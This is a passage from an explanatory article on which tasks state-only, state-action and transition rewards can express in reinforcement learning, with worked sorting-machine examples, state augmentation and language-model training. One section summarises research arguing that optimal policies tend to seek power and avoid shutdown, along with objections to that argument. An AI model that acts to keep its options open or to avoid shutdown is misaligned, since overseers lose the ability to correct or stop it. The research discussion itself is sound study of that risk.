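If such a mix exists, no v can satisfy all the inequalities of the test. If some v did, multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up would give a left side larger than the right. But both sides are averages of v over the same distribution, so they are equal. Conversely, if no v satisfies all the inequalities, such a mix always exists by Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities.

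In the sorting machine, the mix gives weight 1/2 to sending a red item right and 1/2 to sending a blue item left. With these weights, the deviations and the sorter's own actions both put half of the items in each bin, so a reward that depends only on the bins cannot distinguish the deviations from the sorter's own actions.

The weights need not be equal. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b, in which every transition is possible:

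| Current state | Chance of moving to state 1 after a | Chance of moving to state 1 after b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The policy that takes b in state 0 and a in state 1 fails the test. Deviating from it in state 0 lowers the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, and deviating in state 1 raises it by 0.2. These changes cancel when weighted by 1/3 and 2/3. Batra shows that b is optimal in both states if state 1 has the higher reward, and a is optimal in both if state 0 does. Two of the four policies pass, as in the sorting machine.

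The proportion of policies that fail can be far smaller than the half that these examples might suggest is usual. Suppose each of n states has two actions. Switching actions in a state changes the next-state probabilities by amounts that sum to zero. The n lists of changes therefore lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so some weighted combination of them must cancel. If the dynamics have no special structure, there is only one such combination, apart from scaling, and it involves every state. Only two policies then fail. One is the policy whose deviations all have positive weights in this combination, and the other takes the opposite action in every state. With 10 states, that is 2 of 1,024 policies.

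State-only rewards fail more often when actions have the same effects in different states. In the sorting machine, each push has the same effect on a red item as on a blue one. When two states share their dynamics, no state-only reward can make different actions uniquely optimal in them.

Even a slight difference in transition probabilities can change the result. Suppose pushing an item left sometimes jams the machine, which adds a fifth state where the agent can only wait for the next item. If 1% of red items and 3% of blue items jam, a reward of 1 in the left bin, 0.98 in the right bin and 0 everywhere else expresses the sorting task. Pushing left has an expected reward of 0.99 for a red item and 0.97 for a blue one, compared with 0.98 for pushing right, so the agent pushes red items left and blue items right, but only because their jam rates differ.

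If the true jam rate were 2% for both colours, no state-only reward would work. But rates estimated from the machine's records would probably differ slightly, and the test would then pass by mistake. If the records happened to show more jams for red items, the recovered reward would have to be higher for a jam than for either bin.

Komanduru and Honorio represent each deviation as a point and show that a policy can be uniquely optimal exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the origin lies on the boundary, small errors in the estimated dynamics can move it to either side. The reward their method recovers still makes the policy optimal if the error in the points is at most half the gap by which the policy passes this test. Their bound on the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving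 the gap quadruples the bound. A designer who works from estimated dynamics should therefore check the size of the gap as well as its sign.

### Sets of optimal actions and policy orderings

A designer may be happy with more than one action in some states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, for any reward signature, the optimal policies are exactly those that keep to a list of allowed actions in each state. Expressing such a task with a state-only reward requires numbers v for which all allowed actions in a state lead to the same expected v and every other action leads to a lower one. The formula for R(s) then uses this shared expected v, and the test again does not depend on the discount factor.

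The sorting machine's owner could allow left, right or both for each colour, which gives nine possible tasks. State-only rewards can express only three of them: "always left", "always right" and "either way for both colours". They can't express "red left, blue either way" because red items require the left bin to have a higher v than the right bin, and blue items require the two to be equal.

For a policy ordering, the designer has to compare occupancies. A state-only reward ranks policy 1 above policy 2 when

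Σ R(s) [ρ₁(s) − ρ₂(s)] > 0,

and ties them when the sum is 0. If ties are allowed, there are 75 ways to rank the machine's four policies. State-only rewards can produce three of them: a tie between all four, or a ranking with all-left and all-right at opposite ends, in either order, and the sorter and reverse sorter tied in the middle.

Unlike the test for a single policy, the result for an ordering can depend on the discount factor. Imagine a robot that first enters either an office or a hall and, at every later step, stays where it is or moves to the other room. Its owner ranks three policies, from best to worst:

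1. Enter the office and stay there.
2. Enter the hall, move to the office and stay there.
3. Enter the office and change rooms at every step.

The first comparison requires the office to have a higher reward than the hall. The second comparison then requires policy 2 to have a higher office occupancy than policy 3. The occupancy is γ²/(1−γ) for policy 2 and γ/(1−γ²) for policy 3. At γ = 0.9 these are 8.1 and 4.74, so a reward of 1 in the office and 0 elsewhere expresses the ordering. At γ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.67, so no state-only reward can express it. A state-only reward can express the ordering only when γ is above about 0.618.

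### Common failures

Many familiar tasks pass the test. For example, if a robot has to reach a charging station by the shortest route, v can be minus the number of steps remaining, because each correct move leaves fewer steps than the alternatives do. If two routes are equally short, the version of the test for sets of optimal actions applies.

**Two actions have the same effect but different costs.** A heating system might warm a room equally well with gas or electricity. If the state records only the temperature, both actions lead to the same next state, so they have the same expected v and neither can be strictly better. A state-only reward can favour the cheaper fuel only if the state also records something that the choice affects, such as an energy meter reading.

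**The agent must act in a particular way.** A driver should signal before turning, and a care robot should knock before entering a room. If the state records only the position of the car or robot, signalling or knocking does not change the next state. The inequality fails for the same reason as with the heating system, although no cost is involved here.

**Later states do not record what made the choice right.** The sorting machine is one example, and a pharmacy robot that has to give each patient the correct one of two medicines is another. If the next state records which medicine the robot dispensed but not who received it, a reward on that state can at most favour one medicine for everybody. This failure is easier to overlook because the two actions lead to different states, and a designer who checks one patient at a time will find a suitable reward for each. The conflict appears only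 when the same v has to work for both patients. Recording the patient in the state along with the medicine removes the conflict.

**The required action is a compromise between other actions.** Suppose a delivery company's dispatch system can send each van down either of two routes or press a button that picks one of them at random. The company wants it to press the button, so that neither neighbourhood gets all the traffic. If the next state records only the route, the expected v of pressing the button is an average of the expected v for the two routes, so it cannot exceed both. A state-only reward can at best make all three actions equally good, which also allows the system to send every van down the same route.

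## What rewarding actions adds, and which tasks stay out of reach

Once the reward can depend on the action, a designer can make the heating system use the cheaper fuel, the care robot knock and the dispatch system press its button. A state-action reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, in any environment. It still cannot express some tasks, and a transition reward cannot express those either. Rewarding actions also lets a designer prescribe behaviour without stating its purpose, which causes problems when circumstances change.

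### Making any deterministic policy optimal

Let π(s) again be the action that the desired policy takes in state s. Let the reward R(s,a) be 0 when a = π(s) and −1 for every other action. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a value above 0. The desired policy earns 0 at every step, so it reaches this maximum from every state. Any other policy takes a different action in some state and has a negative value when it starts there, so only the desired policy is optimal from every state.

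For the sorting machine, this reward is −1 for each wrong push and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the sorter has a value of 0, all-left and all-right each have a value of −2.63, and the reverse sorter has a value of −5.26.

The construction doesn't use the dynamics or the discount factor, so a designer who knows the right action in each state can write the reward without knowing where the actions lead. The test for state-only rewards, by contrast, requires the next-state probabilities.

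*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* calls the question of whether a reward can express a task "rather trivial" if a task is a single deterministic policy. The paper concentrates on policy orderings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

### Which sets of policies can be optimal

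The same construction works when the designer allows several actions in a state. The reward is 0 for every allowed action and −1 for the rest, so the optimal policies are those that take only allowed actions, including policies that choose among them at random.

Conversely, the optimal policies under any reward have this form. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* uses Q*(s,a), the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Q* is the same for all optimal policies, and a policy is optimal if it only takes actions with the highest Q* in each state, so those actions make up the list.

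The proof requires policies to be optimal from every state, but under the start-state criterion they only need to follow the list in the states they reach.

In the sorting machine, the four deterministic policies form 15 non-empty sets. A state-action reward can express the nine sets that allow left, right or both for each colour. A transition reward cannot express any others, because averaging it over the next state gives a state-action reward with the same values.

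| Task | Number of possible tasks | State-only reward | State-action or transition reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Policy ordering, ties allowed | 75 | 3 | 17 |

The 17 orderings follow from two numbers. Let x be the extra value a policy gains by sending red items left instead of right, and y the same for blue items. The sorter is then worth x more than all-right, the reverse sorter y more, and all-left x + y more. The ordering depends only on the signs of x, y, x + y and x − y, which can combine in 17 ways.

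### Tasks that no reward can express

Suppose the owner wants the arm to push every item in the same direction and doesn't care which. The acceptable policies are all-left and all-right. If a reward makes both optimal, then pushing left and pushing right are both optimal for items of either color. The sorter and the reverse sorter are then optimal too, so no reward expresses the task.

The opposite task cannot be expressed either. Abel and colleagues ask for a policy that uses each of two actions in exactly one of two states, which in the sorting machine means either the sorter or the reverse sorter. They show that the task is inexpressible under any dynamics and discount factor.

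The loose version, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, does not help. The occupancies of the sorter and the reverse sorter add up to the same totals as those of all-left and all-right. The values of the two pairs therefore have the same sum under any reward, so the policies in one pair cannot both have higher values than both policies in the other.

A step in Abel and colleagues' proof about their algorithm gives a more general rule. Changing the action in a single state can improve any policy that is not optimal, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy. If every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, then starting from an acceptable policy, all the policies along the way must be acceptable. So even in the loose version, any acceptable policy must be reachable from any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy.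 All-left and all-right break this rule because they differ in two states and both routes between them pass through an unacceptable policy.

"Always go in the same direction" is also a standard example of an inexpressible task for a robot on a grid, but whether a reward can express it depends partly on where the robot may start. If the robot always starts in the same cell and its moves never fail, the four straight routes share only that cell, so a reward can make every first move optimal and afterwards only the move that continues outwards. The task is inexpressible if the robot may start anywhere, or if a policy also counts as wrong for what it would do in cells it never visits. A better example for a single start is Abel and colleagues' task of going all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same cells, so a reward that makes both routes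 optimal makes both directions optimal in each of those cells, and therefore also allows the robot to step back and forth forever.

No reward can make a randomising policy the only optimal one. If a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, all three actions must have the same expected return, so always playing rock is also optimal. The delivery company's dispatch system avoids this problem only because it has a button that picks a route at random, and pressing the button is a single action that a state-action reward can favour.

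For some other tasks, a reward can express the best policy but not the full ranking of policies. Suppose the owner judges the machine by whichever colour it sorts worse. The sorter comes first, and the other three policies tie because each gets at least one colour entirely wrong. No reward produces this ranking, since it would make the sorter and reverse sorter together worth more than all-left and all-right together, and under any reward the two pairs have the same total.

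A theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* covers this case. It applies to objectives that combine several rewards, here one for each colour. A single reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards also reproduces it. Maximising the worst of several rewards fails this condition except in special cases, and so does maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

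A risk-averse owner might value the logarithm of the return instead of the return itself. The paper proves that, when γ is at least 0.5, two rewards that rank all infinite sequences of states and actions identically have returns that differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking but does not rescale returns in this way, so no reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of another's unless the original return never varies.

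Instructions such as "always be able to return to the start" depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. If the dynamics are known and fixed, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write this into an ordinary reward. But the paper proves that no ordinary reward stays correct under all dynamics, unless the instruction doesn't depend on the dynamics.

### How often random tasks are expressible

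To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments and random sets of acceptable policies. By default, each environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. For every data point they drew 200 sets and ran their algorithm on each. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the dynamics and how much the acceptable policies differed.

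In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew and the policies in them became less alike. It was higher for the loose version than for the strict one. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

The paper doesn't make clear what the reward in this experiment depends on. The pseudocode computes how often a policy visits each state, which suggests a state-only reward, but a related proof uses visits to state-action pairs. A low share of expressible tasks could therefore reflect either the restriction to state-only rewards or the limits of rewards in general.

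Four states and three actions give 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. If every policy reaches every state, a state-action reward can make two policies the only optimal ones only if they differ in a single state. Each policy differs in a single state from 4 × 2 = 8 of the other 80, so state-action rewards can express 10% of all pairs. With six states and three actions, the share falls to 12 in 728, or 1.6%. State-only rewards can express at most the same share.

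The loose version also gives 10%, because two acceptable policies must again be neighbours. With a state-action reward, the two versions would therefore give the same result for sets of two policies. Abel and colleagues report a gap, but it could come from the larger sets they also tried, so it doesn't show which signature they used.

These percentages are a poor guide to the tasks designers usually have in mind, because two policies picked at random have no common purpose. A designer who accepts several policies often does so because some choices don't matter, and those sets of policies are expressible.

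### One reward for several environments

A designer may want one reward to work in several environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues extend their method to this case by pooling the inequalities from all the environments. They also prove that sometimes no single reward expresses a task in all the environments, even though the task is expressible in each one separately.

The proof uses the earlier example of two environments where the actions have opposite effects, and the agent must take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. Suppose the reward is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, with γ = 0.95. In the environment where the first action keeps the agent in place, the required actions take it to state 1 and keep it there, for a value of 18.05. In the other environment, the same actions take it to state 2 and keep it there, for a value of −18.05, the lowest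 possible.

A state-action reward that penalises every action except the required ones avoids this conflict. The same approach works across environments for any task defined by a list of allowed actions for each state, as long as every unacceptable policy reaches a state where it takes a disallowed action.

Policy orderings can create the same kind of conflict for the wider signatures, as Abel and colleagues suspected. Suppose a sorting machine handles one item and then stops, and its owner ranks the sorter first, all-left and all-right tied in the middle, and the reverse sorter last. Let x be the extra return from sending a red item left instead of right, and y the extra return from sending a blue item right instead of left.

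If 90% of items are red, the tie requires 0.9x = 0.1y, so y must be nine times x. If 10% are red, x must be nine times y. A reward can satisfy either condition alone, but it can satisfy both only if x and y are 0, and then all four policies tie. Since x and y don't depend on the colour mix, this argument applies to both state-action and transition rewards.

### Prescribing actions or rewarding results

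The construction that makes any policy optimal is also a familiar design mistake. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a robot that should reach a goal cell in a grid as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until it arrives expresses this task directly, because the undiscounted return is minus the travel time. Knox contrasts this with the mistaken design, which gives a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step.

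While the goal stays in place, both rewards make the shortest routes optimal, but the second penalizes wrong moves instead of time. Bumping into a wall wastes one step and moving away from the goal wastes two, yet the penalty for each is 1. If somebody moves the goal and leaves the reward unchanged, the robot keeps heading for the old cell without penalty. The same happens if the designer was wrong about which moves lead to the goal. A third version, with 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, is worse, because the robot can collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal.

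Knox recommends that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and cites similar advice from Russell and Norvig and from Sutton and Barto. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows how to do the task should put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

However, prescribing behaviour can make learning faster. Abel and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on Russell and Norvig's grid world, where moves sometimes slip sideways. They compared the usual reward for reaching the goal and avoiding the fire with one their algorithm had designed from two acceptable policies. The agent quickly found an acceptable policy under the designed reward. It learned more slowly under the usual reward, and the behaviour it settled on was slightly different because the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Abel and colleagues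 attribute the faster learning to how much knowledge the set of acceptable policies already contains.

In other cases the action matters in itself. Fuel costs money whatever temperature the room reaches, effort wears out a robot's joints, and a care robot should knock even if nobody is behind the door. If a different action with the same result would be just as good, the reward should depend on the result. Otherwise it should depend on the action, and often on the result too. For example, the sorting machine's owner could give 1 for each item in the correct bin and subtract the cost of the electricity each push uses.

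A prohibition also needs a large enough penalty. One published driving reward that Knox lists gives −10 if a drive ends with the car running a red light, but −50 if it ends in a collision or because the car runs out of time. Judged by these final rewards alone, a car about to run out of time scores higher if it runs the light.

A designer who rewards results still has to get such trade-offs right. Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions for driving and found that seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. In a simplified example, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, so its return is 3, compared with 0 for the parked car.

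### Power-seeking theorems and rewards on states

What the reward depends on also affects an argument about the risks of advanced AI. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They also conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when the agent maximises its average reward over time. They define a reward function as one number per state, and the main text does not discuss rewards that depend on actions.

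In the main example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. The right room offers copies of all the left room's options and at least one more. If a reward makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the numbers of the left room's states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better. So among all the ways of reassigning a reward's numbers to states, at least as many favour right as favour left, which is what "most" means here.

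Some behaviours can never be the only optimal ones under a state-only reward. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay in either of two states or move between them. Constantly alternating can't be the only optimal behaviour, because each move would have to lead to a better state than the one the agent just left. A state-action reward can make alternating the only optimal behaviour by penalising every action that stays put.

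Rewarding actions can also change how many reward functions favour shutdown. Suppose each deterministic policy has its own reward function, which gives 0 for that policy's actions and −1 for all others. If the agent's first move can be shutdown, left or right, exactly a third of these functions favour each move, however many states each room contains. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern a different family of rewards. But it does not make state-action rewards safe, since they include every state-only reward as a special case.

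Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also assumes rewards on the current state when restating the model, and objects to the counting on other grounds. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour entering it. Either agents would tend to enter, which gives designers an easy way to contain them, or agents would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, which makes the number of states a poor guide to what they will do.

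Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an agent with one particular reward will behave by reassigning that reward's numbers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

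## Converting one form into another by enlarging the state

The comparisons so far took the states as given. A designer who can change the states can make them record whatever information the reward depends on, which is called state augmentation. With suitable states, a reward on states alone can give the same amounts as any transition reward. The resulting decision problem is usually larger, and some versions also make new policies available to the agent.

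### Splitting the bins

The designer of the sorting machine can replace the two bin states with four: "red in left", "red in right", "blue in left" and "blue in right". This gives the machine six states instead of four without changing its hardware. A state-only reward of 1 in "red in left" and "blue in right", and 0 elsewhere, then expresses the sorting task.

The task now passes the earlier test, because red and blue items lead to different states and a high v for "red in left" does not affect blue items. At γ = 0.9, the sorter has a value of 4.74, all-left and all-right have 2.37 each, and the reverse sorter has 0. These are 0.9 times the values under the original state-action reward, because each reward now comes one step after the push. Dividing the new rewards by γ restores the original values.

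State-only rewards on the six states can express the same sets of acceptable policies and the same policy orderings as state-action rewards on the original four.

### Recording the last step

Splitting the bins took some insight into the task, but a designer can also enlarge the state mechanically:

1. Make each new state a triple (p, b, s), where s is the current state, p the previous one and b the action taken there. The first step has no predecessor, so add one start state for each original state.
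2. From (p, b, s), let action a lead to (s, a, s') with probability T(s'|s,a). Do the same from the start state for s.
3. Set the reward in (p, b, s) to R(p, b, s)/γ, or to R(p, b)/γ if the original is a state-action reward. Set it to 0 in the start states.

With S states and A actions, enlarging the state this way gives at most S²A + S states. For 100 states and 10 actions, the maximum is 100,100. The designer can leave out triples that never occur, so 1,100 states are enough if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The sorting machine has eight possible transitions (four pushes and four ways for a new item to follow a bin), and adding the four start states gives 12 states.

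The enlarged state can often record less. *Lagrangian Method for Q-Function Learning (with Applications to Machine Translation)* (Huang, 2022) uses pairs (s, r), where r is the reward just earned, and defines the new reward as r. In the sorting machine, (left bin, 1) means "red in left" and (left bin, 0) means "blue in left", so this produces the six states of the split bins. With 100 states and rewards of 0 or 1, there are at most 200 pairs. However, the pairs are built for one reward function, so if the designer later wants to give different rewards to two outcomes that used to earn the same reward, the states may not distinguish them.

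Other tasks need a longer memory. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove) considers a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. Recording the whole history would always work, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length of the run. A single yes-or-no entry is enough to reward the robot for having reached a goal at some point. But if the reward depends on whether a condition held exactly n steps ago, the state must record whether it held at each of the last n steps, and this record can take 2ⁿ different values. The paper gives an algorithm that starts with a reward rule written in a formal logic of past events and works backwards to find what each earlier state has to remember.

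### Inserting a state between the decision and the outcome

Russell and Norvig's textbook exercise, available online as aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, asks the student to turn R(s,a,s') into R(s,a), and then R(s,a) into R(s), so that the optimal policies correspond exactly. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, solves the first part with an extra state for each transition:

1. For every possible transition, add an intermediate state pre(s, a, s').
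2. Let action a in s lead to pre(s, a, s') with probability T(s'|s,a).
3. Give the intermediate state a single action, which always leads to s'.
4. Make the reward 0 in the original states and R(s,a,s')/√γ in the intermediate state, and use √γ as the new discount factor.

Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor per step is √γ instead of γ. The reward comes after the first of the two, and dividing it by √γ cancels the extra discount.

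Busa says that the second part uses "the same principle" but does not work it out. If the original reward is on transitions, the first construction already produces a state-only reward, because each intermediate state has only one action, so its reward depends on the state alone. If the original reward is on state-action pairs, a smaller construction works. Taking action a in state s leads with certainty to an intermediate state (s, a), which has a reward of R(s,a)/√γ, and the next state is drawn at random from there. This takes at most S + SA states, or 1,100 in the example with 100 states and 10 actions.

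Averaging the reward over next states would also answer the first part of the exercise, without adding states. But inserting states preserves the reward of every run, which matters for risk and for comparing runs.

### Rewards that are random in themselves

The first two constructions assume that the state, action and next state determine the reward. In Sutton and Barto's example, however, the can-collecting robot might find one can or three on a search that leaves its battery low either way. Ma and Yu cover this case with a theorem that applies to any finite problem in which the reward takes finitely many values. Their construction adds the reward to the record:

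1. Create a state (s, a, r, s') for every combination of state, action, reward and next state that can occur, and a dummy start state for each original state.
2. Start in the dummy state for s with the probability that the original problem starts in s.
3. From the dummy state for s, or from any tuple that ends in s, let action a lead to (s, a, r, s') with probability T(s'|s,a) times the probability of the reward r for that transition.
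4. Make the reward equal to the recorded r in each tuple and 0 in the dummy states.

Although Ma and Yu's "state-based" rewards may depend on the action, the reward in this construction does not, so it is a state-only reward.

The proof that nothing is lost starts with any policy for the original problem and has the new agent do in each tuple what that policy does in the tuple's last state. Every run of the original problem has exactly one counterpart, and induction on the number of steps shows that the two have the same probability. Their rewards are also the same, apart from an extra 0 at the start and a division by γ that corrects for the resulting delay. The distribution of returns is therefore the same, including its variance and its worst cases.

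The dummy states keep the starting probabilities from changing with the policy. In Ma and Yu's earlier version, which applies to a fixed policy, each state is a pair of successive original states. The first pair depends on the first action, so the starting probabilities depend on the policy.

If the reward can take J values, the construction needs up to S²AJ + S states. In a follow-up paper, Ma and Yu name this growth as one of two disadvantages. The other is that a process that kept returning to all its states no longer does so after the conversion, which rules out some methods of analysis. For example, nothing leads back to the dummy states.

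To reduce the number of states, the follow-up paper merges any two that have the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to every other state. In the sorting machine, this first combines the three versions of "red" (at the start, after the left bin and after the right bin) and the three versions of "blue", which leaves the six states of the split bins. "Red in left" and "blue in right" also share a reward and transition probabilities, as do "red in right" and "blue in left". Merging each pair leaves four states: red, blue, "correct" and "wrong". A state-only reward can therefore express the sorting task with the same number of states as the original machine, provided the states record whether the last item was sorted correctly rather than which bin it went into.

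| What the new states record | States in the sorting machine | Deterministic policies in the sorting machine | Most states in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4 | 4 | S |
| Last reward | 6 | 4 | SJ |
| Last state and action | 12 | 64 | S²A + S |
| Last state, action and reward | 12 | 64 | S²AJ + S |
| Current transition, in an inserted state | 12 | 4 | S²A + S |

### Policies that use the extra memory

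All of these constructions preserve the optimal value, after the corrections for discounting, but they differ in which policies they allow. When the state records the last step, the agent can act differently on a red item depending on where the previous item went. The sorting machine then has six states in which the agent has a choice, three for each colour, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies. Four of these match the original policies, and the other 60 depend on the recorded step. Inserted states add no policies, because the agent has no choice in them and the next original state does not record which inserted state came before it.

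According to Bacchus and colleagues, every policy for the enlarged problem corresponds to a policy for the original problem that has the same value and may depend on the past. An optimal policy for one therefore gives an optimal policy for the other. If the original reward is a transition reward, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, so remembering the past cannot raise the optimal value. But if two actions are both optimal in some state, the enlarged problem has additional optimal policies that choose between them according to the past.

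With the extra memory, rewards can also express new tasks. No reward on the original states can make all-left and all-right better than the sorter and the reverse sorter. In the machine with 12 states, the designer can use a state-action reward of −1 whenever the agent sends an item to a different bin from the last one, and 0 otherwise. All-left and all-right then have a value of 0. The sorter and the reverse sorter switch bins whenever the colour changes, so each has a value of −2.13 at γ = 0.9.

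This is consistent with the rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the optimal policies are those that keep to a list of allowed actions in each state. "Send the item where the last one went" gives such a list once the state records the last bin. But the list leaves the first choice open, so a policy that sends everything left if the first item is red, and everything right if it is blue, is also optimal. If the owner objects to that policy, the task is still inexpressible.

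The reward in this example has to depend on the action. Any state-only reward on the 12 states ranks the four original policies exactly as some transition reward on the original states would, so it cannot rank all-left and all-right above the other two. Enlarging the state once only makes up for using a narrower form of reward. To express more than the original transition rewards could, the designer has to combine the enlarged state with a reward that depends on more than the state, or enlarge the state further.

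The enlarged problem can also take longer to learn. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state has to learn three times that red items go left. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) proves a similar equivalence, in which a designer can convert transition-dependent discount factors into state-dependent ones, but warns that the equivalence does not account for how practical it is to learn in the larger problem.

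### Why the forms are equivalent and still differ in power

In the original sorting machine, state-only rewards can express three of the 15 possible sets of acceptable policies, while state-action rewards can express nine. Huang nevertheless describes a reward on states as "equivalent to, if not more general than" rewards that depend on actions.

These statements answer different questions. Huang asks whether, for a given environment and reward, another environment with a state-only reward has the same runs with the same rewards. The constructions above show that one always exists. The counts of three and nine concern what each form of reward can do in one particular environment. Abel and colleagues also hold the environment fixed, and when they consider rewards that depend on the whole history, they ask whether the state space would also have to change.

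In practice, this conversion depends on whether the designer can change what the agent observes. Suppose the program that computes the reward remembers each item's colour, but the agent still sees only "left bin". The agent then receives 1 or 0 in that state without seeing why. Standard Q-learning estimates the value of a push as the immediate reward, which is 0 here, plus the estimated value of the next state. Both colours lead to the same "left bin", so the agent learns the same value for sending either one left and never learns to sort. If the agent cannot see the enlarged state, the designer should keep the wider form of reward and give the reward when the push happens.

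### Text generation

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, and they usually define the state so that it already includes the full history. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens.

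The forms of reward then coincide, apart from timing:

- The text and the next token determine the longer text, so R(s,a,s') cannot express anything that R(s,a) cannot.
- The longer text also shows which text came before and which token the model added, so an arrival reward R(s') can express everything that R(s,a) can.
- A state-only reward can use the same numbers one step later, as long as the agent still receives the reward for the finished text.

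Recent papers accordingly use different forms for the same problem. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses a discount factor of 1 and writes the reward as R(s,a,s'), but this is an arrival reward because it is 0 until the text is finished and then equals a score of the text. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses r(s,a) and a discount factor below 1. Of these two differences, only the one in discounting can affect which answers are best.

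The forms differ again in what they can express when something other than the model adds text. If the model calls a search engine, the results are part of the next state, s', so a reward for useful results has to depend on s'. An arrival reward still works as long as the text keeps both the query and the results. If the software shortens old text to save space, it may delete information the reward depends on.

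The choice of action also matters. *CPGD* (2025) contrasts the token-level description with a response-level one, in which the state is the prompt, the whole response is a single action and the run ends after one step. A reward on the prompt alone would be the same for every response, so the reward must depend on the action or on the finished text. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes an intermediate version, in which each action is a reasoning step and the state contains the prompt and the earlier steps. A designer can then reward each step as well as the final answer.

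A single reward at the end of a response can express every task that step rewards can. The finished text contains every step, so one can calculate the step rewards from it and add them up. Giving this sum as the final reward, with a discount factor of 1, leaves every response's return unchanged. Step rewards can still affect learning, because they provide earlier feedback on which part of a response was good.

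*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that common training methods make little use of the sequence of states. It examines the formulation popularised by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in which a checking program gives a finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question, compares each one's reward with the group's average and spreads the result evenly over the response's tokens. The paper concludes that this is effectively a contextual bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward. It also simplifies GRPO's objective and shows that it closely resembles ordinary training on the model's own responses, with positive weights for correct responses and negative weights for incorrect ones. In tests on mathematical problems,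 this simpler method performed about as well as GRPO.

They also blame the even spreading for the growing length of responses during training. GRPO divides by the number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Their argument depends on the complete record in the state and the even spreading of the reward. A method that estimates how promising each unfinished text is would not treat all tokens alike, even with the same states and final reward.

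Even when the state contains the whole text, rewards cannot express some tasks. Suppose a company wants its model to answer all customers in the same language and does not care whether that is English or French. Each conversation is a separate run, and its text does not show how the model answered anyone else. A reward that makes always using English and always using French both optimal therefore also makes it optimal to switch between them from one customer to the next.

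## When the reward is paid: timing, discounting and the end of an episode

Several of the conversions above moved a reward to the following step. If a run never ends, this usually doesn't change the best policy, and a designer can replace a state-only reward R(s) with an arrival reward R(s') that has the same numbers. Moving rewards can change the best policy if only some of them move, if a decision starts to take more steps than before, or if episodes end.

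### When a delay makes no difference

Take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on without end. Under a state-only reward, its return is

G_state = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Under an arrival reward, the agent receives R(s₁) in the first step and R(s₂) in the second, so the return is

G_arrival = R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …

Subtracting R(s₀) from the first return and dividing by γ gives the second:

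G_arrival = (G_state − R(s₀)) / γ.

All runs from the same start share R(s₀), so both forms rank them identically. They also rank policies identically, even if the start is random, because the policy doesn't influence the first state. In the sorting machine with split bins, switching to an arrival reward raises the sorter's value from 4.74 to 5.26.

An arrival reward therefore expresses the same policy tasks as a state-only reward when runs never end and γ is above 0. On the machine's original four states, neither reward can make the sorter the only optimal policy, even though the agent receives the arrival reward in the same step as the push.

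Paying rewards on arrival can reverse the ranking of runs that start in different states. Suppose one run starts in a state worth 1 and then visits only states worth 0, while another starts in a state worth 0, moves next to a state worth 1 and then earns nothing more. At γ = 0.9, the state-only returns are 1 and 0.9, but the arrival returns are 0 and 1.

### Costs and rewards that arrive at different times

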